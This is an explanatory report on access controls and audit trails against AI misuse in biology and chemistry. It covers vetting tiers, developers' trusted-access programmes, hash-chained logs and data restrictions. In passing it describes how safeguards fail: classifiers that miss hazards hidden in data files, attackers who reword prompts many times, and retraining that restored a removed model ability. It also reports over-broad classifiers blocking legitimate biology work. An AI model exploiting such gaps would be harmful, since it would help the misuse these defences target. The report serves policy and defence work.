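# Audit trails and access controls against misuse of AI in biology, chemistry and other dangerous-materials work

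## What the two safeguards are and whom they are meant to stop

AI models that answer scientific questions can help people develop vaccines, medicines and industrial chemicals, but some of the same help could also be useful to someone building a weapon. To prevent that misuse, developers of the strongest models rely partly on access controls, which limit who may use a capability, and audit trails, which record who used it, when and for what. Both come from ordinary computer security, and banks use similar measures against money laundering, but their use for AI in hazardous science is recent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science on AI risks, several major developers released models with extra protections in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

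### Why the text of a request is not enough

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) starts from a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it because a vaccine has to teach the immune system to recognise those features. Someone who wanted to make a virus harder for the immune system to recognise could ask it in identical words. The question is dual-use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and its wording doesn't show whether a scientist or an attacker is asking. The rest of the conversation is of limited help because the user writes that too and, as Wybitul points out, an adversary can easily make up the context.

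Such overlap is common in medicine. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run into the limits of judging requests by their text. It screens requests to its model Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for restricted content. When a classifier flags something, the system automatically passes the request to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch the company rerouted almost all biology questions this way and accepted many false positives, harmless requests flagged as dangerous. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about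 85% in the company's testing. This mostly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms and coursework. The update kept the filter on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic still advises against using Fable models, up to Fable 5.2, for professional biology research. A more precise classifier could do little for the vaccine researcher, because the researcher's questions are the kind it is designed to catch.

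Filters also miss hazards. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle biosecurity work, found that refusals depend on a request's wording rather than the underlying biology. An agent may refuse a routine task that contains alarming keywords but accept one with a hazard inside a data file. *BioTIER* (2026), another test of refusals, describes developers as choosing between refusing broad categories of biology and answering permissively, with drawbacks either way. The argument for access controls is that they use information from outside the conversation.

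### Permission and record

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) computer security glossary defines *access control* as the process of granting or denying specific requests to use information or to enter a facility. For AI models, the developer usually sets up access tiers, levels of permission that determine which users may use which capabilities and under what checks. Before moving someone to a higher tier, the developer makes a legitimacy check, verifying the person's identity, affiliation, purpose or project. A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one model sold under two names, Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.1, which has safeguards adapted to cybersecurity and the life sciences and is open only to members of trusted access programmes.

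NIST's *audit trail* entry defines the term as a record of who has accessed a system and what operations they performed. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook for system managers, recommends that each entry include the time, the user's ID, the command and the result. With an AI model, the command is a prompt, and the result may be an answer or a long series of actions by an agent.

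An audit trail helps only if the record survives and somebody reviews it. The handbook recommends digital signatures or write-once storage so that an intruder cannot edit the record unnoticed. A log designed to reveal later changes is called tamper-evident. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep prompts or answers after processing them, which leaves little to protect or review. Even when records exist, a reviewer who reads requests one at a time may see nothing wrong, because a patient user can spread a project over many innocent-looking questions or several accounts. Cross-session analysis is meant to catch this by looking for patterns across many conversations or accounts.

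### Prevent, deter, detect, attribute

The two safeguards might do four different jobs, and a system that does one well can fail at the others.

To prevent misuse, a safeguard must act before the user gets help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, classes access restrictions as preventative because the developer vets the user's identity, trustworthiness and intended use before granting access. The developer must therefore correctly judge a person who may not yet have done anything wrong.

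Deterrence works by persuading people who could misuse a system not to. According to NIST's handbook, users are less likely to try to get round security policy if they know a log records their actions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes a similar argument for verifying users' identities, but notes that people can use stolen ones. Deterrence only works if users believe that the record exists and can be traced to them, and if they care about the consequences.

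To detect misuse in time, a reviewer must notice it before the user can carry it out. The same log can be used for a live alarm or for a review the next day, and NIST treats both as legitimate uses. With dangerous materials, reviewers have some time to act, because after the conversation the user still needs to obtain equipment and supplies and carry out laboratory procedures. But the log helps only if someone reads it during that time.

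Attribution comes after an incident, when investigators use the record to reconstruct events and establish who was responsible. It can support a prosecution or clear an innocent researcher, but it doesn't help those already harmed. Wybitul expects simple identity checks to be useful mainly for attribution and deterrence.

The two safeguards depend on each other. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) adapts the methods banks use against money laundering and concludes that identity checks without monitoring cannot detect gradual misuse, while monitoring without verified identities cannot show who was responsible. A designer can also relax one safeguard and rely more on the other. For example, an emergency override sacrifices prevention for speed by giving a user restricted access immediately, with the use logged and reviewed afterwards.

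### Dangerous materials and copyable knowledge

The hazardous domains are usually called CBRN, which stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The *European CBRNE glossary* (2020), from the European standards body CEN, adds explosives. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves explosives out of the term and requires providers always to assess CBRN threats, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Even chemical risks have been tested less than biological ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so most of the evidence on AI safeguards in these domains comes from biology.

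Dangerous materials are easier to track and destroy than a model's answers. The keeper of a freezer of pathogen samples can lock it, count the vials, notice that one is missing and destroy the stock. A user can copy a model's answer to ten places within a minute, and no inventory will show it, because copying leaves the original where it was. If the developer closes the account the next day, the user gets no further answers but keeps the earlier ones. Access controls therefore have to block a dangerous answer before the user receives it.

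Knowledge alone does not cause harm, however, and some experts quoted in the Report hold that novices would still struggle to obtain equipment and regulated materials and to carry out difficult procedures. The important measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available means, such as an internet search. Researchers measure it by giving one group an AI model and another group only the internet, then comparing their work. Because weapons law and treaties restrict such studies, researchers often assign harmless substitute tasks, such as making a pharmaceutical or growing low-risk bacteria.

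### Five kinds of actor

The novice acting alone has little training and no laboratory, and is the person most likely to fail a legitimacy check. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews trials of whether AI helps novices. In one, with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group on tasks done entirely at a computer. The models in the laboratory trial are now old, and Anthropic has assessed that its 2026 model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

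A skilled outsider has scientific training but no approved access. Chan and colleagues suggest that a user with even basic university biology may gain more from a model than a novice does, because that user can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Experts from neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly makes people like these more capable or turns novices into capable users. Skilled outsiders are a difficult case for access control because they can describe a believable project and lack only the credentials.

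An insider is a person with approved access who misuses it, having already passed the access check. NIST's handbook says that managers cannot prevent authorised users from using what they are authorised to use, and can only examine what they did. It gives the example of a personnel clerk who prints far more records than colleagues do. Chan and colleagues are more pessimistic and count monitoring among the things insiders bypass. Whether monitoring exposes an insider depends heavily on their job. In a scenario from Feldman and colleagues, a user who declared an interest in mitochondrial genomes starts generating sequences that resemble viral proteins, and the mismatch triggers a review. An influenza-vaccine researcher who produces the same sequences passes that review, as an honest one should, but a dishonest one would pass too.

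A state programme has specialists, laboratories and secrecy. The US intelligence community judges in its 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites, that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such programmes may get less relative uplift from AI because they are already advanced, but Chan and colleagues warn that a modest gain by a well-equipped organisation can matter more in absolute terms. Developers can block users from sanctioned countries, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that users can disguise their location and that sanctions lists don't fully match the real threats. A government can also give its staff genuine institutional affiliations, which weakens any check that relies on affiliation.

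The fifth actor is someone who could cause an accident without meaning any harm. Specialists distinguish biosecurity, which guards against deliberate misuse, from biosafety, which guards against accidents. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories without the capacity to work safely. The threat of punishment does little to prevent mistakes that people don't foresee. Conditions on access might help, and GovAI proposes that users show biosafety certification before they get the riskiest capabilities. It also proposes a central registry of accidents and near misses to help laboratories learn from errors.

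### Hosted and open-weight models

Everything so far assumes that the developer sits between the user and the model, which is true of hosted models. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and users reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) favour this arrangement because it lets the developer keep control, monitor use and keep the protections in place. They would accept lighter checks on users who get a tool only through an API.

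Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's oversight. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer has no log of what they then ask. The developer also cannot recall the model. Hosting websites can delete the files, which deters casual users, but copies remain elsewhere. Specialised biology tools are often already outside their developers' control in this way. One study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools.

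Some protection can be built into the model's weights. Developers can leave hazardous material out of the training data, which the Report rates as ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added later. But Chan and colleagues describe researchers who further trained the genome model Evo 2 and restored a modest part of an ability it had been missing.

Openness also benefits poorer institutions, which can study and adapt models they could never afford to build, and users, who can keep sensitive data on their own machines. But it limits how long access control works. In February 2026 the Report put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a developer who restricts a new capability gets only months of protection, unless the makers of open-weight models choose to leave the capability out.

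### What each kind of evidence can answer

GovAI researchers noted in June 2026 that the field has no agreed way to evaluate safeguards against biological misuse. Any evaluation therefore has to rely on several kinds of partial evidence.

Theory can show how an attacker should respond to a given chance of detection and penalty, and which of the four jobs are possible in principle, but the real numbers have to come from elsewhere. Controlled experiments provide some of them. Because the researchers wrote the requests, they know which are hostile and can count misses as well as false positives. However, their participants are not real attackers and seldom handle anything dangerous.

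Company records and court files concern real offenders, but they contain only the misuse that somebody noticed. A year with few recorded cases may mean that deterrence worked or that detection failed. Older controls on pathogens, chemicals and nuclear material have a much longer history, including experience with insiders, but they governed physical things that people could lock up and count. Refusal rates, waiting times and researchers' own accounts show how the safeguards hinder people with honest purposes, some of whom need an answer within the hour.

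## How developers decide who gets access

A developer first has to decide which models to restrict to vetted users and what evidence to ask applicants for. The most detailed public guide is the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework of January 2026, in which Carter and Butchello sort biological AI tools into four risk levels and match each level with a set of checks. OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted access programmes under their own rules. All these written rules show what an applicant has to provide, but not how often the checks stop a dishonest one.

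### Four risk levels

The framework covers AI tools trained on biological data, such as genomes or protein sequences, to make predictions or design new molecules. Carter and Butchello based it on interviews with tool developers, funders and biosecurity experts and on a workshop in September 2025, so it reflects expert judgement rather than tests.

To choose a level, the developer first assesses how much the tool could help someone cause harm. The framework gives misuse scenarios for eight categories of tool, from those that design viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells) to those that automate experiments. The developer then considers whether other features of the tool add to the risk. Training on new laboratory data raises the risk, because such data is scarce and may give the tool abilities that other tools lack. So does an ability to produce working designs very different from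 anything in nature, or to work across many kinds of organism.

The framework doesn't combine these factors into a score. In its examples, a broad model of protein or genome sequences is at level 2, while a narrow one that designs variants of a single gene-therapy virus is at level 3. The broad model applies to far more organisms, but nobody has validated it in the laboratory, and the narrow model's ability to design variants that escape existing immunity is more worrying. Carter and Butchello would prefer biosecurity experts to help with each assessment, but acknowledge that many developers have neither the expertise nor the money. Two developers with similar tools could therefore choose different levels.

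The developer must also decide what to give the user. A model consists of code, training data and weights. The code alone may be enough for other scientists to judge a new method. Someone with the code and data can train an equivalent model if they have enough computing power, and someone with the code and weights already has the finished model. With hosted access, the user gets none of these, and the checks are one level lighter.

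| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Broad model of protein or genome sequences, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus common in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
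| 4, high | Learns from genomes of high-risk pathogens and new laboratory data on their variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

### One applicant at each level

Ruth Doyle is a fictional postdoctoral researcher in gene therapy at a small public university. At level 1, she wants a model that predicts which molecules a protein will interact with. She downloads it without giving her name and can pass it on to anyone.

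At level 2, Doyle wants a general model of protein sequences. She can use the hosted version without any check, but to download the model, she registers with her university email address. The developer confirms that the address works and that the university has a legitimate interest in biological AI. A reviewer who doesn't know the university can look at its website. An applicant without an institutional address can instead show membership of a relevant group or give a reasonable explanation of their affiliation. Many biologists already know a similar process from GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes that also requires registration with an institutional email address. The licence lets Doyle share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users.

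The level 3 model designs variants of the virus that Doyle's laboratory uses to deliver genes. She can get hosted access with the same checks as before. For the full model, the developer has to be more certain who she is, and can speak to her by phone or video or check her government identification. It also looks for evidence that she belongs to the scientific community, such as publications, conference talks or a record in ORCID, a registry of researchers. Her work gives her a reason to use the model, but she also has to complete a training course on preventing misuse if one is available. The licence forbids her to share the model with anyone, including colleagues in her laboratory.

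Doyle's gene-therapy research doesn't require the level 4 model, which was trained on data from dangerous pathogens, so the developer should not let her download it. A year later she joins a vaccine project that does require it. She can now send the developer the grant documents and evidence that the university supports or oversees the work. The developer can also contact another person at the university who knows the plans. This is the first step that requires anyone other than Doyle to confirm her intentions.

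If she only wanted hosted access to the level 4 model, she would need a reason but no documented project, because the host could monitor what she did. Carter and Butchello suggest that even simple monitoring of the number or pattern of requests could reveal unusual use, and that the host could ask its heaviest users for more verification. But they describe many of these monitoring methods as underdeveloped. A host that relaxes its checks before it has working oversight would accept extra risk without the protection meant to offset it.

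Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those some companies apply to physical orders. Companies that make synthetic DNA often require documents proving that a customer's institution is legitimate, and a signed approval from its biosafety officer, before they fill an order resembling part of a pathogen or toxin. The framework requires less because an AI tool provides only information. Carter and Butchello say that a tool connected to laboratory robots may need additional oversight.

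Someone also has to check the applicants. An academic group can write a registration page, but it may struggle to keep reviewing applications after the student who built it leaves. One small foundation in the framework's case studies had no formal checks because it mostly worked with people it already knew. Personal acquaintance may be quite a reliable check for a small group, but it doesn't help a stranger like Doyle. Carter and Butchello propose shared platforms that would host tools and verify users for many developers. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has already committed to a platform for its own tools.

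### OpenAI approves organisations

Under the framework, a developer examines Doyle herself, whereas OpenAI mainly examines her employer. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains the application form and contract terms for organisations that want to use its mainline models for biology. The person applying must have a verifiable identity and affiliation and the authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. Doyle would need someone with the authority to bind the university to the terms, because her university email address would not be enough.

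OpenAI's terms allow a broad range of work, including biomedical research, vaccine and drug development, public health, laboratory support, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching. However, an approved organisation may carry out only the activities it described in its application. If a university applied for help with gene therapy, its approval would not automatically cover a later project on influenza. Organisations must tell OpenAI about material changes to the information they gave, and false or outdated information counts as a serious breach of contract.

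The form also covers risks from the organisation's own staff. The applicant attests to having misconduct policies and ways to report problems, such as an anonymous channel. It also attests to basic controls on insiders. Examples of these controls include:

- regular reviews of who has access
- separation of duties, so that no one person holds all the powers of a privileged role
- background checks where appropriate

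A named lead must monitor for insider threats and oversee use of the programme. The organisation must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected or actual misuse, unauthorised access or violation of the terms.

These rules cover what happens after approval, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's checks mostly don't. But they depend on the applicant's own account of its controls, which it gives by ticking statements about its policies on a form. OpenAI can ask for documents before approval and at any time afterwards, but the terms don't commit it to inspecting every applicant. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets the applicant decide whose background to check.

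OpenAI has a separate programme for GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for biology and drug discovery. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), organisations that want access must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have adequate governance and controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. At first, only qualified business customers in the United States could apply. Since 11 September 2026, eligible organisations anywhere in the world have been able to apply, and approved ones receive new versions as they come out.

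OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind but not to all the software around it. Anyone can use a free plugin that connects OpenAI's ordinary models to more than 50 biology databases and tools. Users without access to GPT-Rosalind lack its additional reasoning ability. In an OpenAI test on unpublished RNA sequences, the model's best of ten attempts at a prediction task ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores from human experts.

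OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a page in the company's help centre, describes a third route. Institutions with a service agreement can ask their account representative for an application to use less restricted models. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls as well as the intended use. Even after approval, the models still block content associated with weapons or other acute risks. The page doesn't explain how this programme relates to the public application form, so a university might not know which to use.

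### Anthropic offers one model under two names

According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version is still one model with two sets of safeguards, Fable 5.2 for the public and Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Biologists apply through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, and a separate programme covers cybersecurity.

With this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't have to train a weaker model for the public, and the effect of the restrictions is easier to measure. On a general test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which the public safeguards intervened. But a test that covers many sciences will show only a small difference if few of its tasks trigger the biology filter. The filter can still make the public model unusable for most of a protein designer's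 work.

The withheld ability is also particularly valuable in protein design. Anthropic had outside laboratories test protein binders designed by the earlier Mythos 5.1. A binder is a molecule that attaches to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the designs worked, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. A scientist who fails the legitimacy check cannot get this help, even though the public version uses the same model.

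Anthropic developed the biology programme in partnership with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by early September 2026. At that time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to US organisations, though the company said it wanted to add international partners. On the newer page, Anthropic invites life scientists to apply for Mythos 5.2 and no longer mentions a US-only rule. It gives no eligibility criteria, such as a particular kind of employer, a publication record or a named project.

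This makes it harder to compare the programme with the others. Anthropic may check applicants more or less strictly than OpenAI does. Doyle could learn from OpenAI's terms that she needs an authorised signatory and an insider-threat lead, but she could not prepare for Anthropic's process in the same way. Carter and Butchello recommend transparent and consistent criteria partly so that applicants from less familiar institutions are treated fairly. A developer might keep some of its tests private for security, since an impostor could use a published checklist to prepare. It could still publish the basic requirements and keep how it verifies them confidential.

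Anthropic offers 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions to scientists (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026), but scientists still need to go through the verification programme to get access to Mythos.

Anthropic says that, for approved biologists, the programme changes the safeguards that affect professional life-science work and leaves the others in place. Like OpenAI, the company therefore doesn't treat a person's credentials as enough reason to answer every request.

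### Identity and intent

A legitimacy check can establish who an applicant is more easily than what they plan to do. A working email address shows that the applicant controls an account, a passport shows their legal name, and publications show that they have done scientific work. Grant documents and a call to a colleague can show that a project exists. None of this can show that the applicant will use the model only for that project, or that their intentions won't change.

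The checks can still make misuse harder. An impostor would need a plausible affiliation, a suitable project and another person willing to confirm it to get the full level 4 model. The strictest checks are least effective against someone already working on a relevant project, who would have all of this evidence without forging any of it.

Reviewers can also compare later requests with the project a user declared, but a dishonest user whose requests all fit that project will still pass. OpenAI limits each customer to the uses stated in its access application, although a description such as "vaccine research" would cover a wide range of requests.

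The person using the account may also not be the one who passed the check. Someone could steal Doyle's password, or she could lend it to a student who was never vetted. Software can cause a similar problem. Some experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello thought that basic checks on hosted tools could help keep out AI models and other bots. But if Doyle lets an AI agent use her approved account, the developer still has to decide whether the agent is acting on her instructions, even though it has verified her identity.

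Developers can avoid some of these judgements by blocking certain content for everybody, as OpenAI does with help for weaponisation, because they then don't need to know what a user intends. A universal block works best for requests with no legitimate purpose. For dual-use requests, it would also stop honest researchers, so the developer still has to vet users.

### Who answers for an approved organisation's members

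If anyone uses an organisation's approved credentials in violation of OpenAI's terms, the organisation must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can also suspend access without a refund. Both terms give the organisation a financial reason to supervise its members, and it can usually do so better than a company that has never met them.

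A drug company may find this fairly straightforward, because it employs its scientists and controls their equipment. A university has visiting researchers, students and hundreds of largely independent laboratories. Its named lead may never have met the person using the model, and may not know enough virology to recognise a suspicious request. The lead could ask each laboratory head to supervise their own group, but the arrangement would then depend on people who might themselves be misusing their access.

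The duty to report within 24 hours gives OpenAI a chance to close an account before the user gets more help, but an honest report may also end access for every researcher at the institution. An administrator who sees something ambiguous could therefore be tempted to call it a misunderstanding. The terms cover suspected as well as confirmed misuse, so administrators can't justify waiting for confirmation, but reporting still depends on someone becoming suspicious and being willing to come forward.

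The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework places more responsibility on individual users. They accept a licence, and Carter and Butchello suggest developers of riskier tools could require a signature instead of a click. At level 4, a developer can check whether the institution oversees the project, but the framework's legitimacy checks don't require the institution to appoint someone to watch for insider threats or to report misuse within a fixed time. Anthropic says it vets organisations, but its product page doesn't set out what they must do to supervise their members.

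### Biosecurity Data Levels

Another approach is to restrict the data that biological models learn from. Carter and Butchello report that one participant in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's case studies described a biological AI tool as a condensed form of its training data. If a model never learns from the most hazardous data, developers have less reason to check whether each user can be trusted.

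Researchers including Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University proposed Biosecurity Data Levels in *Science* in early 2026. Their name and structure resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Most biological data would remain open. Controls would increase for data that could teach a model how genetic changes affect the dangerous traits of viruses, and researchers would work with the most sensitive data in secure computing environments.

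A genome sequence records the order of a virus's genetic letters, while functional data records what happened when scientists tested that virus or its variants in the laboratory. A model can learn a great deal from sequences alone, but it can learn which differences matter from experimental results. These results are expensive to produce, and Carter and Butchello call data a key bottleneck for pathogen-related tools. Restricting new experimental data could therefore slow the development of the most hazardous tools, even if older sequences remain public.

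This approach partly avoids the problem that knowing who a user is doesn't reveal what they intend, because a user's motives matter less if the model lacks the relevant ability. But the problem returns when a scientist asks to use the restricted data. The data host has to judge whether the scientist is honest and what may happen to any model they train. If an approved scientist publishes the model's weights, people who could never have seen the data can use what the model learned from it. The controls therefore have to cover the trained model as well as the data.

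Responsibility would fall on the institution that holds the data and on the scientists it approves. A secure computing environment helps because the host can stop users from exporting files, which a licence can only forbid. The arrangement is less useful for general models that learn about biology from textbooks and published papers, and it can't take back data that people have already copied. Further training could also restore an ability that developers left out of a model, as it partly did with Evo 2.

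### Know your customer

Feldman and colleagues' scheme, modelled on banks' know-your-customer rules, has three tiers. Each tier is a layer of protection that applies to every user, not a level of permission.

In the first tier, research institutions vouch for their scientists and take responsibility for vetting them. The model's host handles the other two tiers. In the second, it screens the biological sequences the model produces by comparing them with known sequences and looking for signs of their function. In the third, it monitors each user's behavior over time for mismatches with the research they declared.

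In Doyle's case, the university would check her employment and research before the model host gave her an account. She would not have to send her passport and publications to every developer. If the host later noticed a strange pattern, it could ask the university about her project, and the university could speak to people who know her. A distant developer lacks this local knowledge. The arrangement could also save small developers from running their own verification offices.

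The scheme handles changes in intent better than a single check at registration because monitoring continues. But it needs a fairly precise statement of purpose. A declaration of "protein engineering" would make almost any protein design look normal, while a very detailed one would cause alerts whenever an experiment took an unexpected turn. The second tier may also miss a harmful sequence that looks unlike any known one, because scientists can't yet reliably predict what an unfamiliar sequence will do.

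Dividing the work may also lead each party to rely too heavily on the other. The university may approve a scientist quickly because it expects the host to notice any misuse, and the host may overlook an odd request because the university has vouched for the user. The scheme makes the university responsible for its vetting, but this will do little to encourage care if a careless university faces no consequence. OpenAI's contract is stronger on this point because it names a consequence, although it leaves most of the supervision to the customer.

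Feldman and colleagues argue that developers and institutions could introduce their scheme without new legislation. They could then start sooner, but they could also leave whenever they wanted. A developer that imposed strict checks might lose customers to one that did not. If an institution had to vouch for each user, unaffiliated scientists would have particular trouble getting access.

### Contracts and law

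The Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework is voluntary guidance, and OpenAI's rules take effect through a contract. A government could require similar checks, but two important AI laws leave developers a lot of freedom in how they control access.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by following the accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary. The code gives limiting access to vetted users as one example of a safeguard, so a provider that signs it may choose a different one. It doesn't require an identity document, a project check or an insider-threat lead.

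California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers choose what goes into their plans, so they can rely on other safeguards instead of creating a trusted access programme. If a plan does include vetting biology users, the law makes that commitment more binding than an ordinary company policy.

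Governments can also affect access through export controls, which regulate the supply of sensitive technology, without writing rules for legitimacy checks. In 2026, export controls made Anthropic's Mythos 5, an earlier version of its restricted model, unavailable. Anthropic later announced that the controls had been lifted and that it had restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. An organisation could therefore pass a developer's own checks and still have to wait for the government's permission.

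## What is recorded, who keeps it and who may read it

After a developer approves a user, most of what it learns about that person comes from the audit trail. How much it can learn depends on which details the system saves, how long they are stored and who may read them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and their business customers publicly disputed how these records should be stored and who should have access to them.

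### What a useful record contains

Suppose a safety classifier flags a request from the approved account of Ruth Doyle, the fictional gene-therapy researcher. A reviewer who opens the case a week later needs the following fields.

| Field | What the reviewer can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Verified user | Connect the request to a person, or connect one person's requests with each other |
| Time | Put events in order, or match them with a delivery or an instrument run |
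| Model version and safeguards | Work out what help was available to the user |
| Request | Judge what the user was trying to do |
| Answer | Tell a refusal from a harmful answer, and estimate what the user now knows |
| Tools called | See what an agent did outside the conversation, such as searching a database or starting a machine |
| Classifier result | Learn why the system allowed, blocked or rerouted the request |
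| Reviewer's decision | Find out whether anyone has already looked at the flag, who cleared it and why |

The user field can be hard to fill in because businesses usually reach a model through an API, and thousands of people may send requests under one organisation's account. OpenAI lets a customer attach a code, called a safety identifier, to each request to show which end user it came from. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company added a dashboard that shows blocked requests by these codes. A university could see there, for example, that one person had sent forty of its forty-two blocked requests. But the customer supplies the codes, and if it sends the same one for everybody, the dashboard can't separate one person's blocked requests from another's.

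A model's name may not be specific enough on its own. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so the log has to record the safeguards in force and any fallback. If the log omits the model's answer, a reviewer can't reliably recreate it by resending the request, because a model may answer the same request differently each time.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results.

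The record should also include the reviewers' activity, because a log full of unpublished research is worth stealing and an employee with permission to read it might browse out of curiosity. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff cannot read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag. The system logs each access in an entry that the reviewers cannot suppress or change. Anthropic calls this log tamper-proof. A tamper-evident log, which reveals changes but doesn't prevent them, is a more modest goal and easier for outsiders to check.

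### How a hash chain reveals changes

A hash chain is a common way to make a log tamper-evident. It uses a cryptographic hash function, written H, which turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same text always gives the same code, but changing one letter gives a completely different code. Nobody has a practical way to find another text that gives the same code.

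Whenever the system adds a record, it joins the record to the previous code and computes a new code from the two together:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

Here r_i is record number i, h_i is the code stored with it, and the two bars mean joining one text to the end of another. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. In this example, the codes are invented and shortened to four characters:

- r_1 is "09:00, Doyle signs in", and h_1 = H(h_0 || r_1) = 7c1e
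- r_2 is "09:05, Doyle requests a protein design, classifier flags it", and h_2 = H(7c1e || r_2) = a94b
- r_3 is "09:40, reviewer clears the flag", and h_3 = H(a94b || r_3) = 03fd

If somebody edits r_2 to remove the flag, an auditor who recomputes the chain will detect the change because h_2 will be different, say 5d20 instead of the stored a94b. Replacing the stored code with 5d20 doesn't hide the edit, since h_3 depends on h_2 and will no longer match either. Deleting r_2 also breaks the chain.

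Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every later code. They could also cut off the end, since r_1 and r_2 still form a valid chain without r_3. An auditor can detect either change if an outside party already has a copy of h_3. The log's keeper can therefore send the latest code to an outsider regularly, such as every hour. The outsider learns practically nothing about Doyle's work from the code, but can later use it to prove that the log has changed. Changes to records added since the last copy was sent may still escape notice.

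The keeper can still delete old records under this system. If the keeper deletes all records from before November but saves the last code from October, an auditor can check the chain from that point on.

The chain protects whatever the system wrote, even if it was false. If a student signed in with Doyle's password, for example, r_1 names the wrong person. A reviewer who cleared the flag without reading the conversation also leaves a valid entry.

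A hash chain cannot reveal activity that the system never logged. If an engineer switched off logging for ten minutes, the records before and after the gap would still link correctly. An auditor can only find such a gap by comparing the log with a separate source. For example, providers usually charge by the amount of text a model processes, so a bill for more text than the log contains would suggest missing entries.

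### Why finding patterns requires storage

Under zero data retention, a safety classifier has to judge each request as though it were the user's first.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, of what such a system misses. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. Either question could come from an honest security researcher, but together they may suggest preparation for an attack. Anthropic describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. The version that gets through may look unremarkable without the failed attempts before it.

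Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record. That record could be less than the full conversation. A count of each user's blocked requests might be enough to catch repeated rewording, but catching a biology project spread over many harmless-looking questions would require at least a summary of each question. Keeping the full text also lets investigators search earlier conversations when they learn of a new kind of misuse. Scores calculated at the time of the conversation cover only the misuse that the software's designers had already thought of.

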